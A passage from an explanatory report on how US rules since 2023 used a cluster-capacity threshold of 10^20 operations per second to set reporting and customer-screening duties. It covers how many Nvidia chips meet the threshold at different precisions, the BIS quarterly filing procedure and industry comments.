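# Computing-cluster capacity as a trigger for reporting and customer-screening duties

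## How computing clusters are measured and what a legal trigger is

Companies do the enormous amount of arithmetic needed to train a large AI model on computing clusters, which are large groups of specialised AI chips connected by a fast network so that they can work on one job together. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States have used two measures of computing to identify companies that should report to the government or check their customers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a particular model. Capacity is the largest number of operations per second that a cluster could perform in theory, regardless of how the owner uses it.

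Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from the developers of certain powerful models and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2023). The initial threshold was 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) for models and 10^20 operations per second (OP/s) for clusters.

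A legal trigger is a threshold that creates a duty when crossed. A model trigger is a threshold on a model, usually on its training compute, and the duty falls on the developer. A cluster trigger is a threshold on hardware capacity, and the duty falls on whoever owns, operates or supplies the hardware. California's legislature copied the 10^20 figure into SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Later laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, did not include cluster triggers. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls and industry surveys, issued a rule with its own capacity threshold to limit Chinese companies' access to American chips.

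### Chips and the network between them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at once, and training a neural network consists mostly of these operations. Nvidia's H100 was a leading chip when the order appeared. According to the technical reference page *peak FLOPS*, it has 528 units called tensor cores, each of which can perform 1,024 operations per tick of the chip's clock, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second. The chip can therefore perform about 989 trillion operations per second, or roughly 10^15. That figure is for 16-bit numbers. The chip is faster or slower at other precisions, which matters a good deal when a legal threshold depends on the figure.

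A chip's theoretical maximum speed can be calculated from its design without running it, and adding up the chips gives the capacity of the cluster. Supercomputing specialists have long distinguished this total from measured speed. HPCwire's *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word* explains that supercomputers are usually rated by the speed they reach on a standard benchmark program. The executive order instead used the theoretical maximum. This makes the threshold easy to apply, since an owner needs only a specification sheet and an inventory, but the legal figure is higher than the speed of any real training run.

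A cluster needs fast links between its chips. A developer who trains one model on thousands of chips gives each chip a share of the training data or a piece of the model, and the chips must exchange their results before each new step can begin. If the links are slow, expensive processors stand idle. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how cloud companies could help enforce AI rules, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) wrote that the clusters then used for frontier models had thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators, and that training large systems with the technology of the time required chips in the same physical place. This is why the order's definition of a cluster included a location and a minimum network speed as well as a capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

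Running a finished model for its users, called inference or deployment, requires less communication between chips. Each user's request can go to a small group of chips, and the groups exchange little data. A warehouse of poorly connected chips might therefore serve millions of users but be poorly suited to training a large model. A well-connected cluster is a harder problem for a regulator because it suits both uses. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer can use a given set of accelerators for a single training run, several small ones or deployment, and that capacity alone doesn't show which.

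### Owner, operator, customer and developer

The owner of the chips, the operator, the cloud customer and the model developer can be four different parties. For example, an investment company (the owner) might buy the chips and hold title to them, while a data-centre company (the operator) installs them, supplies power and cooling, and keeps them running. A third firm (the cloud customer) might rent a block of the machines for six months and sublet them to a start-up (the developer), which trains the model. The executive order was written with such chains in mind, since its provisions on foreign customers cover resellers, lessees and sub-lessees. Some companies fill all four roles themselves. Meta, for instance, provides its computing power mainly to itself.

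Much frontier development takes place through partnerships that fall between the two extremes. Heim and colleagues cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. In these cases the developer and the operator are separate companies, but their close commercial ties make the developer an unusual customer.

A compute provider is a company that rents out computing power, but Heim and colleagues also use the term for firms that supply only themselves. Otherwise, they argue, a large technology company could avoid a duty by describing its use of its own machines as internal. Some months earlier, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had leaned toward the same definition but left the matter for further work with the industry.

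Renting also lets customers use chips without possessing them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes customers who use chips in another company's data centre and receive no hardware, software or technology. A rule on the sale or shipment of chips may not reach these customers. According to the law firm, the 2026 export rule places obligations both on companies that supply advanced chips and on those that possess them afterwards.

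The drafter of a cluster trigger has to choose whether the duty falls on the cluster's owner, its operator, or the developer using it, and that choice limits what the government can learn. An owner can count the chips. An operator knows how long they ran and who paid, though that customer may be a reseller. Only the developer can be relied on to know what the training run was for.

### A rate and a total

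The cluster figure, 10^20, is a rate, like a speed in kilometres per hour, while the model figure, 10^26, is a total, like a distance in kilometres. The model figure is therefore not a million times larger than the cluster figure, because the two measure different things. Engineers write OP/s for the rate and OP for the total, or FLOP/s and FLOP when they mean floating-point operations, which are operations on numbers with a fractional part.

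People often confuse operations per second with total operations, partly because the abbreviation "FLOPS" can stand for either. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*, participants puzzled over a statement that used the same word for the speed of the human brain and for the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. One participant pointed out that the fastest supercomputer of the day managed about 10^18 operations per second, so a figure of 10^23 for GPT-3 could only be a total. Another, who had published estimates of training compute, complained that readers often took them for a measure of performance.

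Time connects the two quantities. If a cluster worked at its full theoretical speed, the length of a training run would simply be the total divided by the rate. No cluster does, because chips wait for data and for each other, machines fail, and software seldom keeps every circuit busy. Utilisation is the share of the theoretical maximum that the run actually achieves, and it enters the formula as a fraction between 0 and 1:

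time = training compute / (capacity × utilisation)

The order sets one threshold for models, 10^26 operations, and another for clusters, 10^20 OP/s. A cluster exactly at its threshold, running at full use, would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to produce a model exactly at the other threshold. At a utilisation of one third, the same run would take three times as long, or about 35 days. One third is a reasonable working value; Heim and colleagues assumed 34% in an illustration.

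If a threshold of 10^20 operations per second omitted the words "per second", it would cover almost any serious user of a single chip. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak performs 10^20 operations in about 28 hours. The same chip would need some 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, which is why developers need clusters.

Turned round, the formula gives the amount of computation available in a period:

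training compute = capacity × utilisation × time

At one-third utilisation, a cluster of 10^20 OP/s performs about 10^27 operations in a year, enough to train ten models at the 10^26 threshold. Heim and colleagues call the computation available to a customer over a contract the customer's "compute budget". A provider can estimate it by multiplying the peak speed of the rented chips by the hours rented and by either an assumed or a measured utilisation. Both estimates are upper bounds on the training compute of any single model, because the customer may have used part of the budget for something else.

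Compute providers already have everything the first method needs. Cloud companies bill for chips by the hour, and Egan and Heim note that they can convert chip-hours into operations. Capacity, however, has the advantage of being fixed on the day the operator connects the machines, whereas a model's training compute is only a plan until the run is over. This difference in timing is one of several reasons the two triggers cover different things.

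### Reporting duties and know-your-customer duties

A trigger determines who has a duty, but not what the duty requires. A reporting duty requires a party to send certain facts to the government without being asked, for instance that it has a cluster above the threshold. Heim and colleagues distinguish this from record keeping, where a provider collects and stores information and hands it over only when the authorities have legal grounds to demand it, such as a warrant.

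A know-your-customer (KYC) duty obliges a business to establish who its customer is and what the service is for. A compute provider under such a duty might ask for proof of incorporation, the names of directors and owners, and a short description of the intended use, and then check the answers against public registries. This information reaches the government only if another rule requires the provider to report it, so KYC duties are often paired with a duty to report the facts that matter. Governments place similar duties on companies in other fields. Airlines, for example, have to check who their passengers are, keep records of them and refuse boarding in certain cases.

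The idea comes from banking. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act, as amended by the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, requires financial institutions to identify their customers, assess each one's risk and look more closely at the risky ones. They must also find out who ultimately owns or controls a company that opens an account, monitor its activity and report anything suspicious. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury, enforces these obligations, and the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, publishes standards that its members write into their own law. Egan and Heim report that regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few institutions complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, and so did evasion. Because banks had to report cash transactions above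 $10,000 in a day, some customers broke larger sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that is now a crime in itself. Egan and Heim also cite an estimate that financial-crime compliance cost $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022.

Egan and Heim expected a scheme for computing to be much cheaper, since only a handful of customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model. They also expected similar evasion, with customers splitting one large project across several accounts or providers. They proposed a threshold on total compute rather than capacity, set at about the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Either total compute or capacity can therefore trigger a KYC or reporting duty.

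### The instruments by date

For the two export rules, the dates below follow A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

- October 2023: Executive Order 14110.
- January 2024: the Commerce Department's proposed rule on foreign customers of US cloud companies.
- September 2024: the BIS proposal on reporting AI models and clusters, and the veto of California's SB 1047.
- January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule, and the revocation of Executive Order 14110.
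- November 2026: the BIS interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors".

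## The 10^20 definition and how many chips it meant

US officials and legislators put the 10^20 threshold into three texts in less than a year and changed the wording each time. The first was section 4.2(b)(ii) of Executive Order 14110, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023). It applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined long-term technical conditions, which the Secretary then had to update regularly. California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (State of California, 2024), used nearly the same sentence. BIS published its proposed replacement for the order's wording in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024.

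| Element | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | SB 1047 (2024) | BIS proposal (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | One data centre | No condition | No condition |
| Network between machines | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Theoretical maximum capacity | 10^20 OP/s | At least 10^20 OP/s | More than 10^20 OP/s |
| Link to AI | "for training AI" | "can be used for training artificial intelligence" | "for AI training" |
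| Sparsity | No rule | No rule | "without sparsity" |
| Multiply-accumulate | No rule | No rule | Counts as two operations |
| Precision | No rule | No rule | No rule |

The order gave the figure as 10^20, which taken literally describes a cluster exactly at the threshold, and the two later texts clarified this by adding "at least" and "more than". The changes to location, network speed and sparsity, however, affected who would be covered. BIS called its figures "proposed updated collection parameters" and invited comments on them, but gave no reason for any of the changes, so the explanations below are inferences from the wording and the hardware.

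### Location and network

The order covered only machines in a single data centre, a term it left undefined. An owner with two halls on one campus would have had to decide whether they counted as one data centre or two. A cluster spread across two cities was outside the definition, however large. SB 1047 and the BIS proposal dropped the condition, so linked sites could count as one cluster.

All three texts describe machines that are "transitively connected". If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even though no cable joins them directly. Large clusters connect their servers this way, through layers of switches. Without the word "transitively", an owner could have argued that each group of servers around a switch was a separate cluster.

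The order counts only links that meet a minimum speed of 100 gigabits per second, or 12.5 gigabytes per second. At that speed, a 100-gigabyte block of data takes eight seconds to cross a link. Nvidia's product page for the H100 lists 900 gigabytes per second for links between chips in the same server, which is 72 times the minimum. The legal test concerns the slower network between servers, and it excludes large collections of machines with ordinary connections.

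BIS tripled the minimum network speed. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) describes the result as a higher threshold than the order's, which is correct for the network but not for the definition as a whole, because BIS also widened the definition by dropping the location condition. The two changes may be connected. Without a limit on location, the word "transitively" could join a cloud company's machines in several regions into one huge cluster, provided that every link between them was fast enough. A higher minimum speed makes that less likely. On this reading, SB 1047, which removed the location condition and kept 100 Gbit/s, had the widest wording of the three.

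The 300 Gbit/s figure also falls between two generations of equipment. InfiniBand, a type of network that Nvidia sells for AI clusters, came first in a 200 Gbit/s version called HDR and then in a 400 Gbit/s version called NDR. Nvidia's performance comparisons pair HDR with clusters of the older A100 chip and NDR with clusters of H100s. If BIS meant the speed of a single connection, a 300 Gbit/s minimum would have separated these two kinds of cluster.

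It is unclear which clusters meet the networking minimums, because none of the texts specifies whether the speed applies to a cable, a chip or a whole server. A server with four 100 Gbit/s ports falls below BIS's minimum if speed is measured per cable but exceeds it if measured per server. The ambiguity matters less with newer equipment. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, provides 800 Gbit/s of networking per chip. A company that buys these cabinets and connects them as designed meets either minimum, even if it intends only to run finished models for customers.

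### What counts as an operation

The order defined a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. An assignment stores a value, and chip makers leave it out of their speed figures, so the order's definition did not match the specification sheets that owners would use.

A more important question for BIS was how to count the paired multiplications and additions of training. The chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C), which engineers call a multiply-accumulate. Because the chip does this in one step, an owner could plausibly count it as a single operation and report half the capacity that a competitor with identical machines would report. In a note in its proposal, BIS counted it as two operations and described this as consistent with industry conventions. Nvidia already counts this way, so its figure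 of 1,024 operations per tick for each H100 tensor core represents 512 multiply-accumulates.

### Precision and sparsity

The choice of precision has a far larger effect. Computers store numbers less precisely when they use fewer bits. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits, a 16-bit number holds about three, and an 8-bit number can take at most 256 values. Neural networks work well with imprecise numbers, so chip designers build circuits that do many more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones. A chip therefore has a different theoretical maximum speed for each format.

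Chips that exploit sparsity have a second set of speed figures. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so a chip that detects zeros in advance can skip those multiplications and use the time for others. This can double the peak speed of Nvidia's recent chips if the model contains enough zeros in the right pattern. A model in training usually has few exact zeros, so the doubled speed is a poor guide to how fast a cluster can train. Nvidia nevertheless puts the doubled speed in its tables. A copy of the H100 data sheet by Nvidia (2024) marks the relevant rows with an asterisk and notes at the bottom that the figures are half as high without sparsity. The Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page, a guide for users of a German university's computing service, has the same note beside Nvidia's current figures.

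The number of chips needed to reach the legal threshold is 10^20 divided by the speed of one chip. For the SXM, the fastest version of the H100, Nvidia's figures give the following results.

| Precision | Speed of one H100 (trillion OP/s) | H100s needed for 10^20 OP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, with sparsity | 3,958 | about 25,000 |
| 8 bits, without sparsity | 1,979 | about 51,000 |
| 16 bits, with sparsity | 1,979 | about 51,000 |
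| 16 bits, without sparsity | 989 | about 101,000 |
| 32 bits, Nvidia's TF32 format, without sparsity | 495 | about 202,000 |
| 32 bits, standard format | 67 | about 1.5 million |

The last two rows differ so much because the chip's tensor cores, which perform most of the computation in AI training, can process TF32, a reduced format, but not standard 32-bit numbers. Standard 32-bit arithmetic runs on the chip's slower general-purpose circuits.

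The number of chips also depends on the version, because the H100 also comes as a slower plug-in card. The 2024 data sheet lists 1,600 trillion OP/s for the card at 16 bits with sparsity, while the Tübingen page lists 1,513 trillion. Without sparsity, an owner would need 125,000 cards by the first figure and 132,000 by the second. The "theoretical maximum" is therefore open to some argument, although this difference matters far less than the choice of precision.

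In the week of the order, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported that it was unclear whether the government expected figures at 64, 32, 16 or 8 bits. It guessed 16, because AI companies usually report performance at that precision. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The AI Executive Order*, also chose 16 bits and concluded that the order would cover a cluster of around 50,000 H100s. The firm took the per-chip speed of 1,979 trillion OP/s from Nvidia's table, so its estimate assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, a cluster would need twice as many H100s to reach the threshold at 16 bits.

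BIS removed this source of disagreement by adding the words "without sparsity", which halves a cluster's capacity compared with the maker's headline figure. On Morrison Foerster's reading of the order, an owner of 60,000 H100s has about 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s and must report. Under the BIS wording, the same chips have 5.9 × 10^19 OP/s at 16 bits, below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^20 at 8 bits, above it.

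The text can be read to support either precision. A "theoretical maximum" is most naturally the highest speed the hardware can reach in any format, and the order counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so the 8-bit figures qualify. But all three texts also connect the capacity or the cluster with training AI. Under the order and the BIS proposal, this could mean that the relevant speed is the one at the precision developers use for training. Morrison Foerster describes 16 bits as the format for training neural networks. That would have been right for most models in 2023, but Nvidia was already advertising the H100's 8-bit circuits as a way to train large language models faster, so the precision used under such a rule could change as training practice did.

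The consultation on the BIS proposal didn't settle the matter. Two trade associations, SIIA (2024) for software and information companies and CCIA (2024) for computer and communications companies, asked the agency to set a common method for counting computing power. Both pointed to principles for measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Neither mentioned the precision at which owners should calculate a cluster's capacity.

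Adding a phrase such as "at 16-bit precision" to the definition would have settled how many H100s the threshold meant. US export controls instead use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second by their length in bits. Morrison Foerster expected some companies to build clusters just below the threshold, as Nvidia had designed chips just below the limits in earlier export controls. Because the definition did not specify a precision, some owners might not have needed to change their plans, since a defensible choice of number format would have put their existing cluster below the threshold.

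### Why 10^20

Neither the order nor the BIS proposal gives a reason for choosing 10^20. The closest thing to an official explanation concerns the threshold for models. Morrison Foerster cites a *Time* report in which someone who attended a briefing on the order recalled an official saying that the administration had set the threshold so that it would miss current models and probably catch the next generation of leading ones. The official seems to have been discussing the figure of 10^26 operations. An official may have chosen 10^20 for clusters for a similar reason, but the published texts contain no record of this.

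The usual explanation for the 10^20 OP/s figure is that a cluster of that capacity, at one-third utilisation, could train a model with 10^26 operations in about 35 days, a realistic length for a large training run. This connection is an inference, but two features of the official texts support it.

The order itself connects the two numbers in section 4.2(c)(iii), which deals with foreign customers of US cloud companies. Until the Secretary of Commerce decided otherwise, that provision covered a model if it required more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster meeting the 10^20 definition. The drafters evidently expected companies to train such models on such clusters. BIS wrote that it wanted information from companies that were developing powerful models, that planned to, or that "have the computing hardware necessary to develop dual-use foundation models". The order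 uses that term for general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. If the cluster threshold was meant to identify companies with the necessary hardware, the drafters needed to estimate how much was necessary, and they could have done so by dividing 10^26 by the length of a plausible training run.

This explanation doesn't show why the threshold had to be 10^20, because smaller clusters could do the same training run more slowly. At the same utilisation, a cluster half that size could finish in about 70 days, and one a tenth the size in a little under a year. Allowing three months for training instead of one would have given a threshold of about 4 × 10^19. The figure of 10^20 looks like a round number near the top of the reasonable range, which kept the number of reporting companies small.

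The threshold was very high relative to older models. Morrison Foerster gives the training compute of the largest version of GPT-3 as 3.14 × 10^23 operations. A cluster at the threshold could repeat that training run in 52 minutes at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about two and a half hours at one third of that speed.

### Fewer chips each year

The legal threshold stayed at 10^20 while chips became faster. According to the hardware news site Wccftech, Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, each perform 2 × 10^15 OP/s at 8 bits without sparsity, and the Blackwell chips that followed perform 5 × 10^15. By Nvidia's figures, a cabinet of 72 Blackwell chips is half as fast at 16 bits as at 8. For Rubin, the 2026 generation, Wccftech lists training speeds of 17.5 × 10^15 OP/s at 8 bits and 4 × 10^15 at 16 bits. The table gives the number of chips needed to reach the threshold, using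 speeds without sparsity for the H100 and Blackwell and the published training speeds for Rubin.

| Chip | 8 bits | 16 bits | 32 bits, standard format |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 51,000 | about 101,000 | about 1.5 million |
| Blackwell | 20,000 | 40,000 | about 1.2 million |
| Rubin | about 5,700 | 25,000 | about 770,000 |

The number of chips needed to meet the definition has fallen since President Biden signed the order, to a quarter of the original number at 16 bits and about a ninth at 8 bits. In standard 32-bit arithmetic it has only halved, because Nvidia has focused its designs on shorter number formats.

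The lack of a precision rule has therefore become a bigger problem with each chip generation. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and a Rubin chip is more than four times as fast. Nvidia now also lists a training speed for a 4-bit format called NVFP4. At Rubin's NVFP4 speed of 35 × 10^15 OP/s, about 2,900 chips reach the legal threshold, and they fit into 40 cabinets. Wccftech lists the same 8-bit speed for Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, but at 4 bits Blackwell Ultra is one and a half times as fast. A company that replaced its Blackwell chips with the same number of Blackwell Ultra chips would report either the same capacity or 50% more, depending on the format.

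Whether a site meets the legal threshold of 10^20 OP/s can depend on the number format used to measure its capacity. Nvidia describes a complete reference site of 40,000 Rubin chips that draws 100 megawatts. Its capacity is 1.6 × 10^20 OP/s at 16 bits, 7 × 10^20 at 8 bits, and 1.4 × 10^21 for training at 4 bits, which is fourteen times the threshold. In the TF32 format, its capacity is only 8 × 10^19, below the threshold.

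The chip generations can also be compared by electricity use. An H100 of the faster type draws up to 700 watts, so the 101,000 chips that meet the threshold at 16 bits need about 71 megawatts, excluding servers and cooling. Nvidia's 100-megawatt site works out to 2.5 kilowatts per Rubin chip with everything included. At that rate, the 25,000 Rubin chips that meet the threshold at 16 bits would need about 63 megawatts, and the 5,700 that meet it at 8 bits would need about 14. With Rubin chips, the 16-bit threshold therefore still corresponds to a large industrial facility, although one that many more companies could afford to fill, while the 8-bit threshold corresponds to a modest one.

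### How many companies were over the line

In September 2024, BIS estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters, and described all of them as well-resourced technology companies. The estimate combines the two thresholds, so fewer companies may have had a large enough cluster. It also counts companies, each of which may own several clusters. The range starts at zero, which suggests that the agency was unsure whether anyone had crossed either threshold, even though it had sent AI developers a mandatory survey that January.

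Clusters may nonetheless have accounted for much of the upper figure. BIS also wrote that the order's compute threshold for models exceeded the compute used to train all or virtually all models then in use. If so, few companies could have qualified through a finished model, and the others would have needed enough hardware or a very large training run under way.

The largest clusters passed the threshold on most readings of the definition. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, described Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest cluster in the world. The paper, which argued against exporting Nvidia's H20 chips to China, put an order of more than 1.3 million H20s at over six times the size of Colossus. If that compares numbers of chips, Colossus had roughly 200,000. At the speed of an H100, 200,000 chips have a capacity of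 about 2 × 10^20 OP/s at 16 bits without sparsity, twice the legal threshold. In the standard 32-bit format, they would reach only about 13% of it. Probably nobody intended to exclude the world's largest AI cluster, which is a good reason to reject the 32-bit reading.

Colossus, with about 200,000 chips of the H100's speed, was at twice the threshold. With Rubin chips, an owner needs an eighth as many, or 25,000, to reach the threshold at 16 bits, and Nvidia's 100-megawatt reference site is well above it. A company no longer has to own one of the world's largest clusters to be covered. The number of clusters above the threshold also depends on the precision used to measure them. It will be much higher at 8 bits, where 5,700 of the newest chips are enough, because many more sites have the capacity of 5,700 to 25,000 of them than have more.

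### Updating the number

BIS expected some of this, writing that the number of companies covered would grow as the technology advanced and that updates to the technical conditions might limit the growth. The order let the Secretary of Commerce make these updates, so officials could correct an ageing threshold without new legislation. SB 1047 was less flexible. From 2027 a state agency would have set new training-compute figures for the bill's definition of a covered model, but the bill's definition of a computing cluster fixed the figure at 10^20.

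It isn't obvious that an update should raise the number. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, argued for lower thresholds in its comment on the BIS proposal. MIRI (2024) pointed out that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, and estimated that the amount needed halves roughly every eight months. MIRI was discussing the threshold for models, but its argument also applies to clusters, because a developer who can reach a given level of ability with half the operations can do it in the same time with half the capacity. Faster chips are a reason to raise the threshold, since a fixed one covers more and more owners whose clusters are ordinary for their time.

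The two arguments rest on different purposes. A government that wants to know who can build a model of a given ability should lower the threshold as training methods improve. If it wants reports only from the few companies with the largest clusters, it should raise the threshold as chips improve. BIS's stated purpose fits the first aim, but its remarks on limiting the number of companies fit the second.

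MIRI also proposed that owners give BIS an inventory of the types and quantities of chips in each cluster and the specifications of the connections between them. The order required owners to report only a cluster's existence, location and total computing power. If the precision used to calculate that total is unknown, a figure of 2 × 10^20 could describe 200,000 H100s or 50,000. With an inventory, BIS could look up each chip's speed, calculate every cluster's capacity at the same precision, and repeat the calculation if it later changed the threshold.

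## Reporting large clusters to the US government

Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 created two reporting duties. Section 4.2(a)(i) applied to companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to. They had to tell the government about their training activities, the results of their safety tests, and the ownership and protection of their model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Section 4.2(a)(ii) applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They only had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This duty didn't depend on having a model or planning to train one, so it applied equally to AI developers and to investment companies that bought chips and rented them out.

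The order required the Secretary of Commerce to impose these duties, and BIS first did so through a mandatory survey issued on 26 January 2024, just under three months after the order. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule, section 702.7 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

BIS sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models, according to its notice in the Federal Register. Companies that only owned hardware apparently did not receive it, although the order's second duty was written for owners of every kind. The comment on the later proposal by the trade association SIIA, *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), gives some idea of the questions. SIIA wanted BIS to reconsider the benchmarks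 it collected, its focus on whether a company would "pause" development, and its assumptions about how much outside evaluators decide, all of which concern models.

### The quarterly procedure

The proposed rule covered "U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and entities formed under US law, including their foreign branches. BIS defined "company" to include universities and research centres. The location of an entity's machines did not matter, so an American company's cluster in Norway would have been covered. A cluster in Texas owned directly by a Singaporean company, without an American subsidiary, would have been exempt, because the definition included foreign individuals in the United States but not foreign entities. The order itself had no such nationality limit.

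The proposal would have required a covered person to email BIS every quarter in which it engaged in an "applicable activity" or planned one within six months. Those activities were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster above the threshold of 10^20 OP/s. The emails would be due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. If BIS found a notification or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit it, and a further 14 each time BIS still found gaps. It would have seven days to respond to requests to clarify an answer, unless BIS granted an extension. The proposal set no deadline for BIS to send its questions.

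Suppose the rule had been in force. Lakeshore Compute, an invented company, rents out AI chips in Ohio and trains no models of its own. In March, it orders 48,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for delivery in September. Their combined capacity at 16 bits, without sparsity, is 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s, so the planned cluster is over the threshold.

Lakeshore's April notice must cover everything it plans to do until 15 October, including the new cluster. If BIS sends its questions on 1 May, the answers are due on 31 May. If BIS finds them incomplete and writes back on 10 June, Lakeshore must resubmit by 24 June. If BIS then asks for a clarification on 1 July, Lakeshore has until 8 July to respond. The next quarterly notice is due on 15 July.

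The July notice covers plans through 15 January, so Lakeshore reports the same planned cluster again. Because companies file notices every three months and each covers the next six, any project planned far enough ahead appears in two notices before it happens. BIS can therefore see plans change. Since its previous notice, Lakeshore has decided to buy 60,000 chips, which raises the planned capacity to 1.5 × 10^20 OP/s. In October it reports that it took delivery in September.

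By 15 January the cluster is running at full load and Lakeshore plans no others, so it is unclear what it should file. The order used "possess", which describes a continuing state, but the proposed rule used "coming into possession", which describes an event. Read literally, the rule gives Lakeshore nothing to report for the last quarter of the year. It would affirm that it had no applicable activities, do the same in each of the next six quarters, and then stop filing with BIS while the cluster was still running. But in the preamble, the explanatory part of the notice, BIS said that a company had to keep filing for as long as it met the reporting requirements, and that the seven affirmations began only once it no longer did. If owning a large cluster is enough to meet the requirements, Lakeshore has to file every quarter until it switches the machines off.

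The literal reading also excludes any cluster that its owner had before the rule took effect. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, since in the preamble it extended the duty to companies that "have developed" large clusters.

All three trade associations that commented on the filing schedule noticed the problem. SIIA asked whether BIS expected ongoing reports on clusters in continuous use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked much the same question about a cluster that a company has already reported, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). CCIA proposed letting the company affirm that the cluster was still in operation without resubmitting the details. This seems the best option, since the owner would only have to write one line a quarter and BIS would keep an up-to-date list of the large clusters in the country.

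The fixed dates leave another gap. If a company buys a finished cluster on 16 April without having planned to, its first notice is due 90 days later, on 15 July. MIRI wanted companies to report unplanned developments promptly, for example within one business week, partly so they would have no incentive to start a risky project just after a filing date. MIRI's example was a training run, but a hardware purchase can happen faster and needs less preparation. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also recommends reports outside the quarterly schedule.

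### Cost, secrecy and penalties

BIS estimated that the survey under the new rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. The three trade associations divided this by 15, the highest number of companies that BIS thought might be covered, and got about 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one person's work per quarter. They all considered this much too low, although none offered its own figure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called 333 hours the maximum that BIS expected per company, but it is the lowest average consistent with the BIS estimate, because the hours per company rise if fewer than 15 companies report. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours.

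After surveying its members, the Chamber listed the staff who would have to contribute: infrastructure operators, model developers and testers, lawyers, and the business teams that forecast customers' demand for computing power. The forecasters matter most for a compute provider. Lakeshore decides how many chips to order by predicting what its customers will rent, so its plans for the next six months reveal its view of the market. The other teams would mostly be answering questions about models. The 5,000 hours are therefore a poor guide to the work required by the cluster duty alone, which should be small for a company with one site and an inventory of its chips.

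SIIA and CCIA wanted to report once or twice a year, and the Chamber once a year. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer BIS's questions. The case for less frequent reports on clusters depends on how quickly owners can build them. Lakeshore's project took six months from order to delivery, so a company that reported once a year could plan, build and start using a similar cluster between reports. Reports twice a year, with the same six-month look ahead, would still have covered most planned projects once before completion.

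BIS acknowledged that the information would be "extremely sensitive". Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the law behind the rule, prohibits the government from publishing what companies submit unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. The associations wanted BIS to add that nobody could obtain the reports through a freedom-of-information request. SIIA and CCIA also objected to submitting reports by email. SIIA pointed out that sending an encrypted file in one email and the password in another does not protect the file from an intruder who can read the inbox. It suggested a secure portal like the one that CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, uses to collect software-security declarations. Security matters for cluster reports too, because a complete set would show where the country's largest AI sites are.

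The notice listed no penalties, but a legal briefing republished by Mondaq (2024) warned that if a company failed to notify BIS, the government could compel it to produce the information and could also prosecute it. The Paperwork Reduction Act protects people from penalties for ignoring a government questionnaire that lacks a valid control number. BIS planned to use the number it already had for its ordinary industry surveys, and judged that the extra hours of paperwork were too few to need a new clearance.

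### Questions about models, put to owners of machines

The quarterly email only had to identify the activity. The substance was to come in the answers to BIS's questions, and paragraph (b)(2) of the proposed rule set out the topics that those questions "must address":

- activities related to training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models, and the protection of the training process;
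- the ownership and possession of the models' weights, and the measures taken to protect them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities;
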